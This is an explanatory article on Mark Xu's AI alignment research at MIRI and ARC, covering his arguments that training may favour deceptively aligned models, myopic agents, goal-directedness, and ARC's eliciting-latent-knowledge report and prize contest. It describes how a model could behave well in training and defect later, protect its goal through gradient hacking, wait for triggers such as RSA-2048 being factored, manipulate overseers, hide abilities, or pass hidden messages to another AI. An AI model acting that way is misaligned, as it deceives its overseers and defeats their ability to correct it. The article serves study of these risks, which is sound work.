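# Mark Xu's career in AI alignment, from early posts to theory at the Alignment Research Center

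## Who is Mark Xu, and where has he worked?

Mark Xu is a researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. He began publishing around 2020, did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and by the end of 2021 had joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He did most of his technical work at ARC. He co-wrote its first technical report, on getting a model to report what it has learned even when humans cannot check the answer. His later papers cover heuristic arguments, which resemble mathematical proofs but are less strict, and backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on rare inputs.

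Xu's career is of interest mainly because ARC bet on tackling alignment largely through theory, and did so with very few people. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, the whole research staff at one point consisted of Xu, Jacob Hilton and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. Xu's work from 2021 to 2024 is therefore a good part of ARC's.

### What the field worries about

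A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running it on many examples, scoring the outputs, and using an algorithm to adjust the numbers so that the score improves. The trained network does well on the examples, but nobody chose the method it uses, and usually nobody can work out that method from the numbers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its website that trained systems can behave as though they had goals, and that people find it hard to understand or control what the systems are "trying" to do. ARC works on what it calls intent alignment, training models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise manipulate and deceive. It expects today's methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. It acknowledges that developers may adapt before anything catastrophic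 happens, and says its work is meant to have better methods ready early.

Scores only cover the inputs that appeared in training. Researchers call it distribution shift when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those. Shifts happen constantly, and most do no harm. In July 2023 Xu discussed several cases with Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, a podcast on alignment research. Two of them give no reason for alarm. A model that has learned to add will receive numbers larger than any in its training data, and with luck it will add them by the same method. A model trained only on dates before 2023 may be used in 2024.

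In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. In a toy version that Filan offered and Xu put numbers to, an AI checks every day whether day 50 has come, behaves well if it has not, and turns on humans if it has. Its developers train it up to day 40 and then use it until day 60, so it passes every test they give it and attacks on day 50. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) used a similar example, a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger need not be a date. In the version that Xu called standard, the AI keeps asking itself whether it could get away with murder, and during training the answer is always no. More ordinary training does not obviously help, because deceptive and honest models both behave well in training.

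Researchers work on AI alignment in roughly two ways. Experimental researchers change or test existing models and measure the results. Some look inside trained networks for parts they can understand, such as the induction head, a small circuit that detects when text has appeared before and predicts that whatever followed it last time will follow again. Theoretical researchers try to determine whether a method would still work on models far stronger than today's, before anyone builds those models.

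ARC's version of the theoretical approach is strict. Its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. They can therefore rule out most ideas on paper, without writing the code, and get through many quickly. ARC acknowledges that it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. This seems the obvious complaint to methodical sceptics, and it is fair, because a method that fails in some imaginable world may work well in the actual one.

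The possible benefits of theory are easiest to see with numbers, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist's account of a two-week visit, gives some good examples.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that testing shows does something terrible on at most one input in a million. That bound is far too weak for a model that billions of people will use for years. Lowering it to 10⁻³⁰ by testing alone would take roughly 10³⁰ tests, which nobody can run. But if researchers understood the model well enough to know that catastrophe requires three independent conditions at once, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, they could multiply the probabilities to get a bound of 10⁻³⁰. This works only if the conditions really are independent and somebody can find them inside a real network.

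The two styles overlap more than ARC's reputation suggests. Hilton's talk included experiments on small language models with one to four layers. The visiting physicist, who knew ARC as unusually abstract, found people arguing at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems.

### From MIRI to ARC

Xu's forum profile lists his job and links to his website. Neither the profile nor ARC's team page describes his education.

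The first professional work that Xu documents himself is his research at MIRI. On his blog, he introduced a post about goal-directed behaviour as part of research done "at MIRI with mentorship and guidance from Evan Hubinger", an alignment researcher with whom he also wrote about myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of an action. He did not say whether he was on MIRI's staff. The work was under way by spring 2021 at the latest, because the post is further down the blog than the first instalment of a series of research summaries, and the third instalment came out on 15 May 2021.

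ARC was brand new then. Christiano announced it on 27 April 2021, according to *Alignment Research Center*, an entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Xu kept posting under his own name through the summer and autumn, on subjects from AI timelines to the value of time. The dated list of his posts shows two ARC items on 14 December 2021, the report on eliciting latent knowledge and a hiring notice he signed with Christiano. He had evidently joined by then, and presumably some time earlier, since a technical report takes more than a few days to write, but the exact month is unclear.

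For nearly three years after that, the record consistently shows him at ARC. In early 2022 he helped announce the results of ARC's prize contest for ideas on the report's problem. That August he published a long personal essay on how to do theoretical research. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which he co-authored, came out in November 2022 and was the first of the papers on heuristic arguments. In June 2023 he was again helping to recruit theorists. When Filan interviewed him the next month, he was an ARC researcher working on ways to notice when a model produces an output for a different reason than it did in training.

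In September 2024, ARC released *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), and Xu's list includes a companion post on backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. A week later, he published his own essay on estimating the risk of very rare failures in neural networks. ARC's next paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), refers readers to that essay for more on the subject.

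Xu was still working on ARC's agenda in October 2024. Replying to comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, he mentioned the agenda, "which I spend most of my time trying to derisk and advance". He described his day job as trying to get "benign generalization" out of machine learning, which means getting models to carry their good behaviour over to inputs they never saw in training.

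Xu stopped being a full-time researcher at ARC sometime between October 2024 and May 2026, when the team page listed him as an external research collaborator. By 20 September 2026 the page listed Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer as the five full-time researchers. Xu's forum profile still lists him as doing alignment research at ARC, but profiles go out of date, and the team page is the better guide. The LessWrong entry that names him as one of three researchers does little to date the change more precisely. It was last edited in December 2024 and still listed Christiano as a current researcher, months after he had taken a government job. Neither the profile nor the team page gives a new employer for Xu.

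### Who ran ARC in the meantime

Christiano came to ARC from OpenAI, where he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He did early work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Under him, ARC had a theory group and, for a while, a project called ARC Evals, which tested what models could do and later became a separate organisation, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Xu's papers belong to the theory side of ARC's work.

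By April 2024 Christiano was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He later became technical lead at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton was ARC's president in May 2026. By July Christiano described himself on his home page as ARC's executive director, and on 4 August he published a post titled "Returning to ARC". In September he was also ARC's president, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In mid-November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still introduced him as head of ARC in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

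Xu stopped working full-time at ARC while Hilton was president, before Christiano returned, so Christiano's return doesn't explain the change.

### His advice on where to work

In 2024, while still at ARC, Xu wrote some short notes on where other safety researchers should work. In one, Xu suggested that too many were going to Anthropic and too few to Google DeepMind.

Part of his case was that Google owns a great many computers and employs a lot of talented people, so DeepMind might well end up building the smartest models. Xu wanted whoever did that to have a flourishing safety department. Anthropic rented its computing power, and he could imagine a supplier such as Amazon starting a rival effort and keeping most of its computers for itself. He also suspected that Anthropic's stronger safety culture, which made it a more pleasant place for safety researchers, drew in more of them than was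 best for the field. DeepMind had recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had picked Anthropic for its location now had an alternative. He had heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he admitted he had no first-hand evidence of this.

Xu acknowledged that culture also counts against his argument, because safety work at DeepMind would involve more politics and bureaucracy and might be less productive as a result. How much that matters depends on whether a researcher's impact comes mostly from the research itself, which Xu thought possible but not that plausible. He did not say where else the impact would come from. Presumably he meant influence on what the company does. If so, his whole argument depends on a safety team being able to change a very large company from within, and he gives no evidence for that in the note.

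He thought it mattered more whether people worked at a company building the most advanced models or elsewhere, such as at ARC, the nonprofit Redwood Research or a government institute. People tend to think about how a job at a leading lab could help their careers, and Xu asked them to think as hard about how it could hurt, for instance by making them look "corrupted" later.

He later explained that he had used that word to describe how the wider world might see lab employees after an AI disaster short of extinction, or if public dislike of the companies grew. He compared them to someone who joins an oil company to cut its emissions but is still distrusted by some climate campaigners. He did not think the safety staff at DeepMind or Anthropic were corrupted, and apart from some mild ill feeling in corners of Twitter and Reddit, he did not think others saw them that way yet.

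In an October 2024 note, Xu argued that many alignment researchers should think hard about moving to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they aren't aligned.

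## What did he argue in his early posts and with Evan Hubinger?

Xu's earliest posts on alignment mostly explain other people's arguments. Two of them, both from 2020, carry the same disclaimer that very little of the content is original and that Xu fleshed out the arguments and constructed examples. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* works through an argument by Christiano, later his boss at ARC, about an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and gives far more weight to short ones. Some short programs would simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might work out that somebody was using their behaviour to make predictions and change that behaviour to suit themselves. People still argue about this, and the LessWrong index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists an April 2025 post by Cole Wyeth titled "Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument".

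*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) set out the worry that recurred in most of Xu's work with Hubinger in 2021.

### Why training might favour deception

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, changes a model in small steps, each in whatever direction most improves its score. Xu asked what sort of model this would produce if training went perfectly. He assumed that any sufficiently powerful model is an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective.

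He distinguished three kinds of model that would do perfectly in training, which he called internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. He explained them with an analogy, credited to Buck Shlegeris, in which the Christian God wants humans who share his values. An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal, just as Jesus wants what God wants. A corrigibly aligned model has a "pointer", a goal of doing whatever the training objective turns out to be, just as Martin Luther studies the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and does well in training as a means to it, just as Blaise Pascal obeys God because he expects to go to heaven.

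There is only one way to be Jesus, and there are few ways to be Luther because reliably pointing at the right thing is difficult. But a great many goals could lead someone to act like Pascal. So if you picked a model at random from all those that do perfectly in training, it would probably be deceptive.

SGD doesn't pick at random, so Xu also compared how quickly it would reach each kind. Early in training, SGD quickly improves a model's rough proxy for the training objective, but the gains shrink as the proxy gets better. Once the proxy agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, Xu thought, improving it further has 99% less benefit. A model trained to imitate what people would say might do nearly as well by saying things people find reasonable, and very few examples would distinguish the two. Pointers have the same problem. If a model is supposed to protect swans but its pointer covers only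 white ones, SGD won't correct the error until the model encounters a black swan.

Meanwhile, learning more about the world continues to improve the model's performance. A model that predicts text will sometimes have to predict text about SGD, so it learns how training works. Once it has a long-term goal and knows that it is in training, it can protect the goal by behaving well. Since the model then already scores well, SGD does little to change the goal, and further training mostly makes the model better at deceiving.

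Xu compared this to raising an alien baby to have human values, where you have to teach it before it grows up. He thought the model would usually grow up before learning those values, because having the right goal, or a good pointer to it, requires a good understanding of the world, and that understanding is roughly enough for deception.

He also gave a toy calculation in which four quantities rise towards 1 along curves he chose: the model's knowledge of its environment, its alignment, the quality of its pointer and its power. The model starts deceiving at step 125, long before its pointer is good enough. Other curves could change that order, and Xu said the example leaves out a lot.

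### What Xu and his readers counted against it

In much of the post, Xu considers why the argument might be wrong. One objection is that developers could keep supplying examples that expose the proxy. If a model that should pick apples has learned to pick round red things off trees, they can show it red ornaments, light bulbs and tomatoes, which gives SGD errors to correct again. Xu answered that a deceptive model that understands the objective well will pass these tests too. The hard cases might even lead it to understand the objective better, and so to deceive better.

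Deception also takes computation, because the model has to keep checking whether it is safe to defect. Xu thought the check could take very little computation. The model could run it once every hundred episodes, or wait for news that somebody had factored RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored.

A deceptive model might also fail to protect its goal from SGD. On this point, Xu discussed gradient hacking, where a model ties its goal into many of its other computations so that any change to the goal damages its performance everywhere. He added that the model only has to believe it can protect its goal, and that SGD might instil this belief even if it is false.

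He conceded that limits on computation might marginally favour aligned models. He also thought that if SGD prefers simple models, it should slightly prefer corrigibly aligned ones, because a pointer is probably simpler than a separate goal. And he was "cautiously optimistic" about myopia, since a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to give anything up for later. But he still concluded that SGD might systematically favour deception.

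The best objection in the comments concerns the argument's starting point. Xu begins with a model that is already an optimizer and has some understanding of the training objective. But the commenter pointed out that a new model has no goal at all, and that caring about the distant future takes sophisticated reasoning that training on immediate reward gives it no incentive to learn. The apple-picker would encounter ornaments and tomatoes long before it could recognize them as part of its training. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* made the full case against deception and put the chance of its emerging by default in transformative AI below 1%. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a later talk, Hubinger argued instead that deception is the default outcome and said that most of the existential risk from AI comes from it.

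Much of that huge disagreement is about whether a model gets long-term goals before it understands what its developers want. If it does, Xu's argument has force. But if the understanding comes first, SGD can make the model's goal to do what they want while it is not yet deceptive and would not resist the change. The post gives no strong reason to expect one order over the other, so the commenter seems to have found a real gap in the argument.

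Another reader questioned Xu's claim that deceptive models have an advantage because they can work out the training objective while running. The reader argued that a model with the honest goal of working out the objective and following it would have the same advantage, but admitted that a model would be unlikely to pick up this goal early in training.

### How pre-training changes the case

In *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* (May 2021), Xu applied the argument to how developers build models. They pre-train a model on a broad task, such as predicting text from the web, and then fine-tune it on the task they want, such as summarising articles. Xu argued that, for a given level of ability, this makes deception more likely than training on the final task from scratch does.

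He considered the three kinds of model in turn, starting with an internally aligned model, whose goal after pre-training is to predict text. If developers then fine-tune it to win human approval, replacing its goal is about as hard as teaching the new goal from scratch. But the model has already learned a lot about what people approve of, so SGD can raise the score more easily by getting it to use that knowledge to pursue its old goal.

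Xu argued that a corrigibly aligned model comes out of pre-training with a pointer to the wrong objective, which SGD then has to move. A deceptive model can build its own pointer as it runs, and more capable models can do this faster. He acknowledged that the model's existing knowledge also lets SGD start working on the pointer earlier.

Xu argued that a model that was already deceptive would probably know it was in pre-training and expect fine-tuning to follow. He thought fine-tuning would then be "overwhelmingly likely" to leave it deceptive.

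Xu said the argument applies only if pre-training produces one of the three kinds of model. A commenter thought language models probably aren't any of them, because there is no correct next word when a model is writing text, so it is unclear what aiming at accurate prediction would mean. The commenter thought it more likely that SGD had produced a bundle of heuristics that matches human writing quite well, but allowed that the argument might work if the pre-training task were itself reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act for reward. Hubinger, too, has reportedly said he doesn't think pre-training is likely to create deception. Xu left open whether pre-training was good for alignment overall.

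### What later experiments found

In 2020 and 2021 these were arguments about hypothetical models. Researchers have since tested some of the pieces on real ones.

In early 2024, researchers trained language models to deceive, then gave them safety training. The models' deceptive reasoning survived, and adversarial training, which corresponds to Xu's example of the ornaments and tomatoes, made it more deceptive. This fits Xu's prediction. But because the researchers trained the models to deceive deliberately, the result is little evidence of whether ordinary training would create deception, and one critic doubted that we could learn much from it about deceptive reasoning in general.

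*Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, is relevant to the pre-training argument. Pre-training makes big updates on a lot of data, while alignment makes small updates on limited data, and the speaker reported that aligned models tend to slip back towards their pre-trained behaviour. Deception was clearer in more powerful models and tended to persist. These findings support Xu's general suspicion that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo the effects of pre-training. They support his mechanism less strongly, because a model can return to its pre-trained behaviour without planning to deceive.

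Xu's model deceives because it understands training and has a goal to protect, but bad training data alone can also make models dishonest. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned openly available language models on examples of bad behaviour and found that the models became dishonest more broadly. When they mixed misaligned examples into the data for an ordinary fine-tuning task, as little as 1% was enough to cut honest behaviour by over 20%.

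### Agents that ignore the future

*Open Problems with Myopia*, which Xu wrote with Hubinger in early 2021, explains why one argument for myopic agents doesn't quite work. The argument is that deception means giving up reward now for more reward later, so an agent that never makes that trade should have no reason to deceive.

Their basic example is an agent that imitates a human and cares only about the current step. It would never give the human an overly simple plan just to make the human easier to imitate later. But a myopic agent could still do enormous damage through incompetence, for example if it saw someone buying paperclips and wrongly inferred that people want as many as possible.

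To find the problems, Xu and Hubinger used an example in which an agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now to get more later, as a deceptive model does, so they wanted agents that reliably press it. A myopic agent apparently should, because it doesn't care about the next episode.

Now suppose the agent realises that the agent in the previous episode reasoned in exactly the same way. If agents like it press, it gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, a total of −9. If they refrain, it gets 0. So it refrains because doing so is better for it in the current episode, even though it doesn't care about the future at all. Choosing as if for everyone who thinks like you is called superrationality.

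An agent that doesn't know where it is in time can also decide not to press. Suppose the penalty is changed so that every agent after step 1,000 loses 10 by pressing. An agent that gives itself a probability *p* of being past that step expects to gain 1 and lose 10*p* by pressing, so it refrains if *p* is above 10%. Similarly, a model unsure whether it was in training or already in use might deceive as a precaution.

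The definition also has a more basic problem. An agent could myopically pursue the goal "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger thought SGD was unlikely to produce such perverse goals in practice.

One remedy they suggested was a "dumb decision theory", under which agents would always betray their own copies, never reason about which copy they are, and never turn themselves into smarter agents. A reader found it alarming that the fate of the world might depend on keeping AIs dumb in particular ways while they got smarter in all others. The reply was that such an agent needn't be dumb in any deep sense and might think the other agents were giving up utility for nothing, though it was a bit awkward that the others would in fact do better. The same reader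 thought that building such agents would be about as hard as aligning them. That seems right, since the agents would need very specific beliefs about their own origins.

Another commenter was more hopeful, at least about reward-seeking agents. The commenter argued that common reinforcement learning methods already push such agents to betray each other if the training environments include the right situations, though these methods do little about an agent's uncertainty over where it is.

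The post's original example was an agent that maximises human approval, which Xu and Hubinger described as safe in theory. A reader replied "Lol no", and they eventually replaced the example with the imitator.

### Defining agents from the inside

All of this depends on what is going on inside the agent, and two more posts try to explain what that means. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (March 2021), part of his MIRI research, Xu distinguished two senses of having a goal. Something has a goal behaviourally if assuming the goal helps you predict what it does, and mechanistically if you can divide its insides into a goal and a process that pursues it. Someone who usually tells the truth is behaviourally honest, while someone who cares about telling it is mechanistically honest. During training, a deceptively aligned model would have the intended goal only in the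 behavioural sense.

Xu conjectured that, in varied enough environments and for complicated enough goals, anything that behaves as if it had a goal will also have one internally. He posed this as a research question and didn't try to prove it.

A commenter who had helped write the literature review Xu drew on broadly agreed with him but disputed one of his examples. Xu had said that a maze-solver might behave the same way whether it used good rules of thumb or a systematic search. The commenter replied that the two would not behave the same in every maze, and that if they did, the internal difference wouldn't matter. The problem, in the commenter's view, arises when two mechanisms behave alike in training and testing but differ elsewhere. This is a better statement of the problem than Xu's, and it also describes deceptive alignment.

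*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (April 2021), written with Hubinger, is more formal. It assumes a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, and describes each step with four variables: the state of the environment *e*, the agent's internal state *i*, its action *a* and its observation *o*. Four functions connect them. The agent *decides* on an action from its internal state, the action is *executed* and changes the environment, and the agent *observes* the result and *orients* by updating its internal state.

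Agents then differ in what their preferences are about:

| Preferences over | Example from the post |
|---|---|
| States of the environment | A paperclip maximizer |
| Internal states | A bot that cares only about being happy |
| Observations | A game-playing agent that values seeing a high score |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch |

Each agent maximises the expected sum of *U*(*c*ₜ, *t*) over all time steps *t*, where *c*ₜ contains whichever of the four things it cares about. This defines the simplest kind of myopia exactly, as the case where *U* is zero at every step after the present one.

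Xu and Hubinger hoped that an agent with preferences about its own decision function would be safer. An agent that picks whichever *action* will win the most approval may try to manipulate its overseer, for instance by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. An agent that picks the *decision function* people most approve of should avoid open manipulation, because people don't approve of functions that manipulate them. But it might still adopt a function that only looks safe, or hide its abilities so that people would ask it easier questions.

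They acknowledged the weaknesses. Real agents are part of their environment, and nobody knows what an agent would do if it discovered that the boundary between itself and its environment was fictional. Behaviour also doesn't usually reveal what an agent's preferences are about. If Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, the natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike observing herself step into the machine. Rewarding good behaviour therefore can't guarantee the right kind of agent. They suggested rewarding the right internal workings directly, which would require much better tools for seeing inside models.

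Xu had surveyed such tools a month earlier in *Transparency Trichotomy*, which compares inspecting a trained model, training it to be understandable, and choosing a design that is easier to understand. A critic said the real difficulty was that nobody knew what "understanding a model" meant. The reply was that the post had indeed made "~0 progress" on that problem but might still be a useful way to frame the options.

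Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there was still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. They used both of Xu's approaches on a language model navigating a grid, comparing its moves with the best possible ones and examining its internal representations.

Xu also wrote about reasoning in general. His very short post *Strong Evidence is Common* starts with someone asking his name. Before he answers, the odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, the other person would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. His two-word answer must therefore have multiplied the odds by 20,000,000, which is about 24 bits of evidence.

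## What did he do in ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge?

In his posts with Hubinger, Xu repeatedly faced the problem that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal what is going on inside a model. At ARC he worked on a narrower version of this problem, called ELK. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could get a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, collaborated extensively on the writing. The three write as "we" almost throughout, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Xu's.

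*ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the work, described the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard. ARC didn't claim to have solved it.

### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it for them. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

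The ratings depend heavily on what the video shows. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of those might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture and still get high ratings. More cameras would help, and the authors thought it sensible to have plenty, but they didn't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

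Yet the predictor seems to contain information about the trick, since it could hardly predict what a hacked camera will show without representing the hack somewhere. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore adds a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about what really happened. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can easily spot any tampering, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers as people who watched. They would then hope it keeps answering honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

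### Why the same data fit two reporters

To see how this could go wrong, the authors supposed that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

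They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, then sets the human variable to match. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

In the training cases, people are always right about what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But if somebody steals the diamond and fakes the video too well for anyone to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people use the human simulator to choose plans, they are again rewarding the AI for fooling them. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will score better because it copies them.

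Chatbots have the same problem. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* contrasts an AI that tells the truth with one that tells people what they already think is true. Training that never distinguishes between these behaviors doesn't favor either.

This worry needs fewer assumptions than the deceptive alignment in Xu's earlier posts. The best objection to his 2020 argument was that training gives a model no reason to care about the distant future. That objection doesn't apply to a human simulator, which has no long-term goal and doesn't need to know it is in training. Xu and his co-authors still expected work on ELK to help with deception, because in both cases training has to favour an honest model over another that scores just as well.

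### Builder against breaker

The authors looked for solutions by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which it might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter after all. Otherwise the builder has to propose a new way to train the reporter.

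But the breaker wins only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years isn't.

The first few rounds are about better training data. Suppose one person, the operator, runs the machinery and tries to fool another, the observer, and the reporter has to match the operator's answers. Humans might be able to think of a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, as the builder hoped. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter does perfectly in training but still misses an attack based on some fact about transistors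 that no human knows.

The builder can then bring in AI assistants to teach people more about the world. But the authors wanted a method that adds only a little to the computation already needed to train the AI, and training a network to predict something may take much less work than getting people to understand it. They compared a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. If explaining takes much more work, the vault's AI will still know things its overseers don't. The authors concluded that better data wouldn't be enough, and turned to penalties based on how the reporter works internally.

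One penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out the rip, because only then is it clear what people will notice. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind each answer, including any of the predictor's computation it used, since honest answers should need less.

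The breaker answers with a more careful robber, who first hacks the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. Once the predictor has computed the hack, it can be inferred that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter therefore finishes before an honest one if it stops as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the reporter may learn it.

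The authors thought some of their other counterexamples were weaker. They couldn't rule out, for instance, that cleverly chosen questions would make honest translation the quickest method. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited other people to take the builder's role and propose solutions. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it, and $50,000 if it contained an idea ARC hadn't considered that looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants had until 15 February and had to address nine features that make ELK hard, such as the possibility that the human picture of the world is far simpler than the predictor's. ARC warned them that better data probably wouldn't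 be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box".

ARC wanted ideas from the contest, but it also wrote that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

In a comment on the EA Forum, Xu wrote that he would consider someone a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about 10 hours with the report, 10 hours clearing up confusions and 10 hours trying out ideas. He had in mind people new to alignment with a technical background, such as a degree in maths or computer science. For people who had already thought about alignment a lot, he suggested two to eight hours, and he expected many existing researchers to need less than one. He added that somebody who fails this test might still be a good researcher. One entrant reported spending 20 to 30 hours in total, and came away understanding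 the report well enough to nitpick it but without a solution they were excited about.

ARC reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that the first round brought in 30 proposals from 25 people, and that it awarded $70,000 to eight of them. The biggest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Jacob Hilton, who later became ARC's president, won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another.

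By the end ARC had received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, which apparently includes the first round. Nobody won the $50,000. These were the main winning ideas, with ARC's replies:

| Proposal | Why it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The reporter can hide messages to the other AI in answers that nobody can check |
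| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change |
| Penalise using too many parts of the predictor | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may keep only what people would believe |
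| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that the others make sense | The reporter can read the alteration as a coded instruction and invent answers to suit |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start using a new way of thinking, with no small step from the old one |

Marks proposed the penalty on sudden changes. Suppose a robber keeps trying to put a screen in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same event, so the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then suddenly reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe.

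The most popular winning idea, proposed by sixteen people or teams, was helping another AI. Many entrants submitted the same few ideas, most of which ARC had already considered.

Many of ARC's replies assume that working out what a person would believe is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If that is false for real models, some of the winning ideas might work. ARC had judged only whether it could still imagine a world in which each idea fails.

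### How Xu described the daily work

In August 2022 Xu wrote *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, most of which came out of long conversations with Christiano. He wrote that theorists work much as experimenters do, though he thought people picture them sitting in a room until they have a brilliant insight. In his account, theorists look at examples, form a hunch, state it precisely and try to prove it wrong, but their examples are thought experiments and toy cases.

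Xu divided the work into four activities: deciding what you want to happen in realistic cases, deciding what that implies for very simple cases, writing an algorithm that handles the simple cases, and finding cases where the algorithm fails. He started to worry if he spent more than about three days on one activity without switching. He described most of the proposals in the ELK report as "potshots", quick attempts at the whole problem that might have worked and taught ARC a lot when they failed.

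One of his toy cases has two cameras. Let *x* and *y* mean that the first and second camera show a diamond, *d* that the diamond is really there, and *h*ₓ and *h*ᵧ that somebody has hacked each camera. Then:

*x* = *d* OR *h*ₓ
*y* = *d* OR *h*ᵧ

A good reporter should answer *d*. Answering "*x* AND *y*" would be bad, since two hacked cameras would make it true. Xu wasn't sure whether "*d*, and neither camera hacked" would be acceptable. If a single hack *h* fools both cameras, *x* and *y* both equal *d* OR *h*. Then *d* and *h* are interchangeable, and a reporter can't tell from the formulas which one is the diamond. Xu next asked what the toy case had left out.

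He also advised researchers to be as specific as possible, to expect concrete progress every few days or weeks, and to avoid "things that smell like philosophy", though not at all costs.

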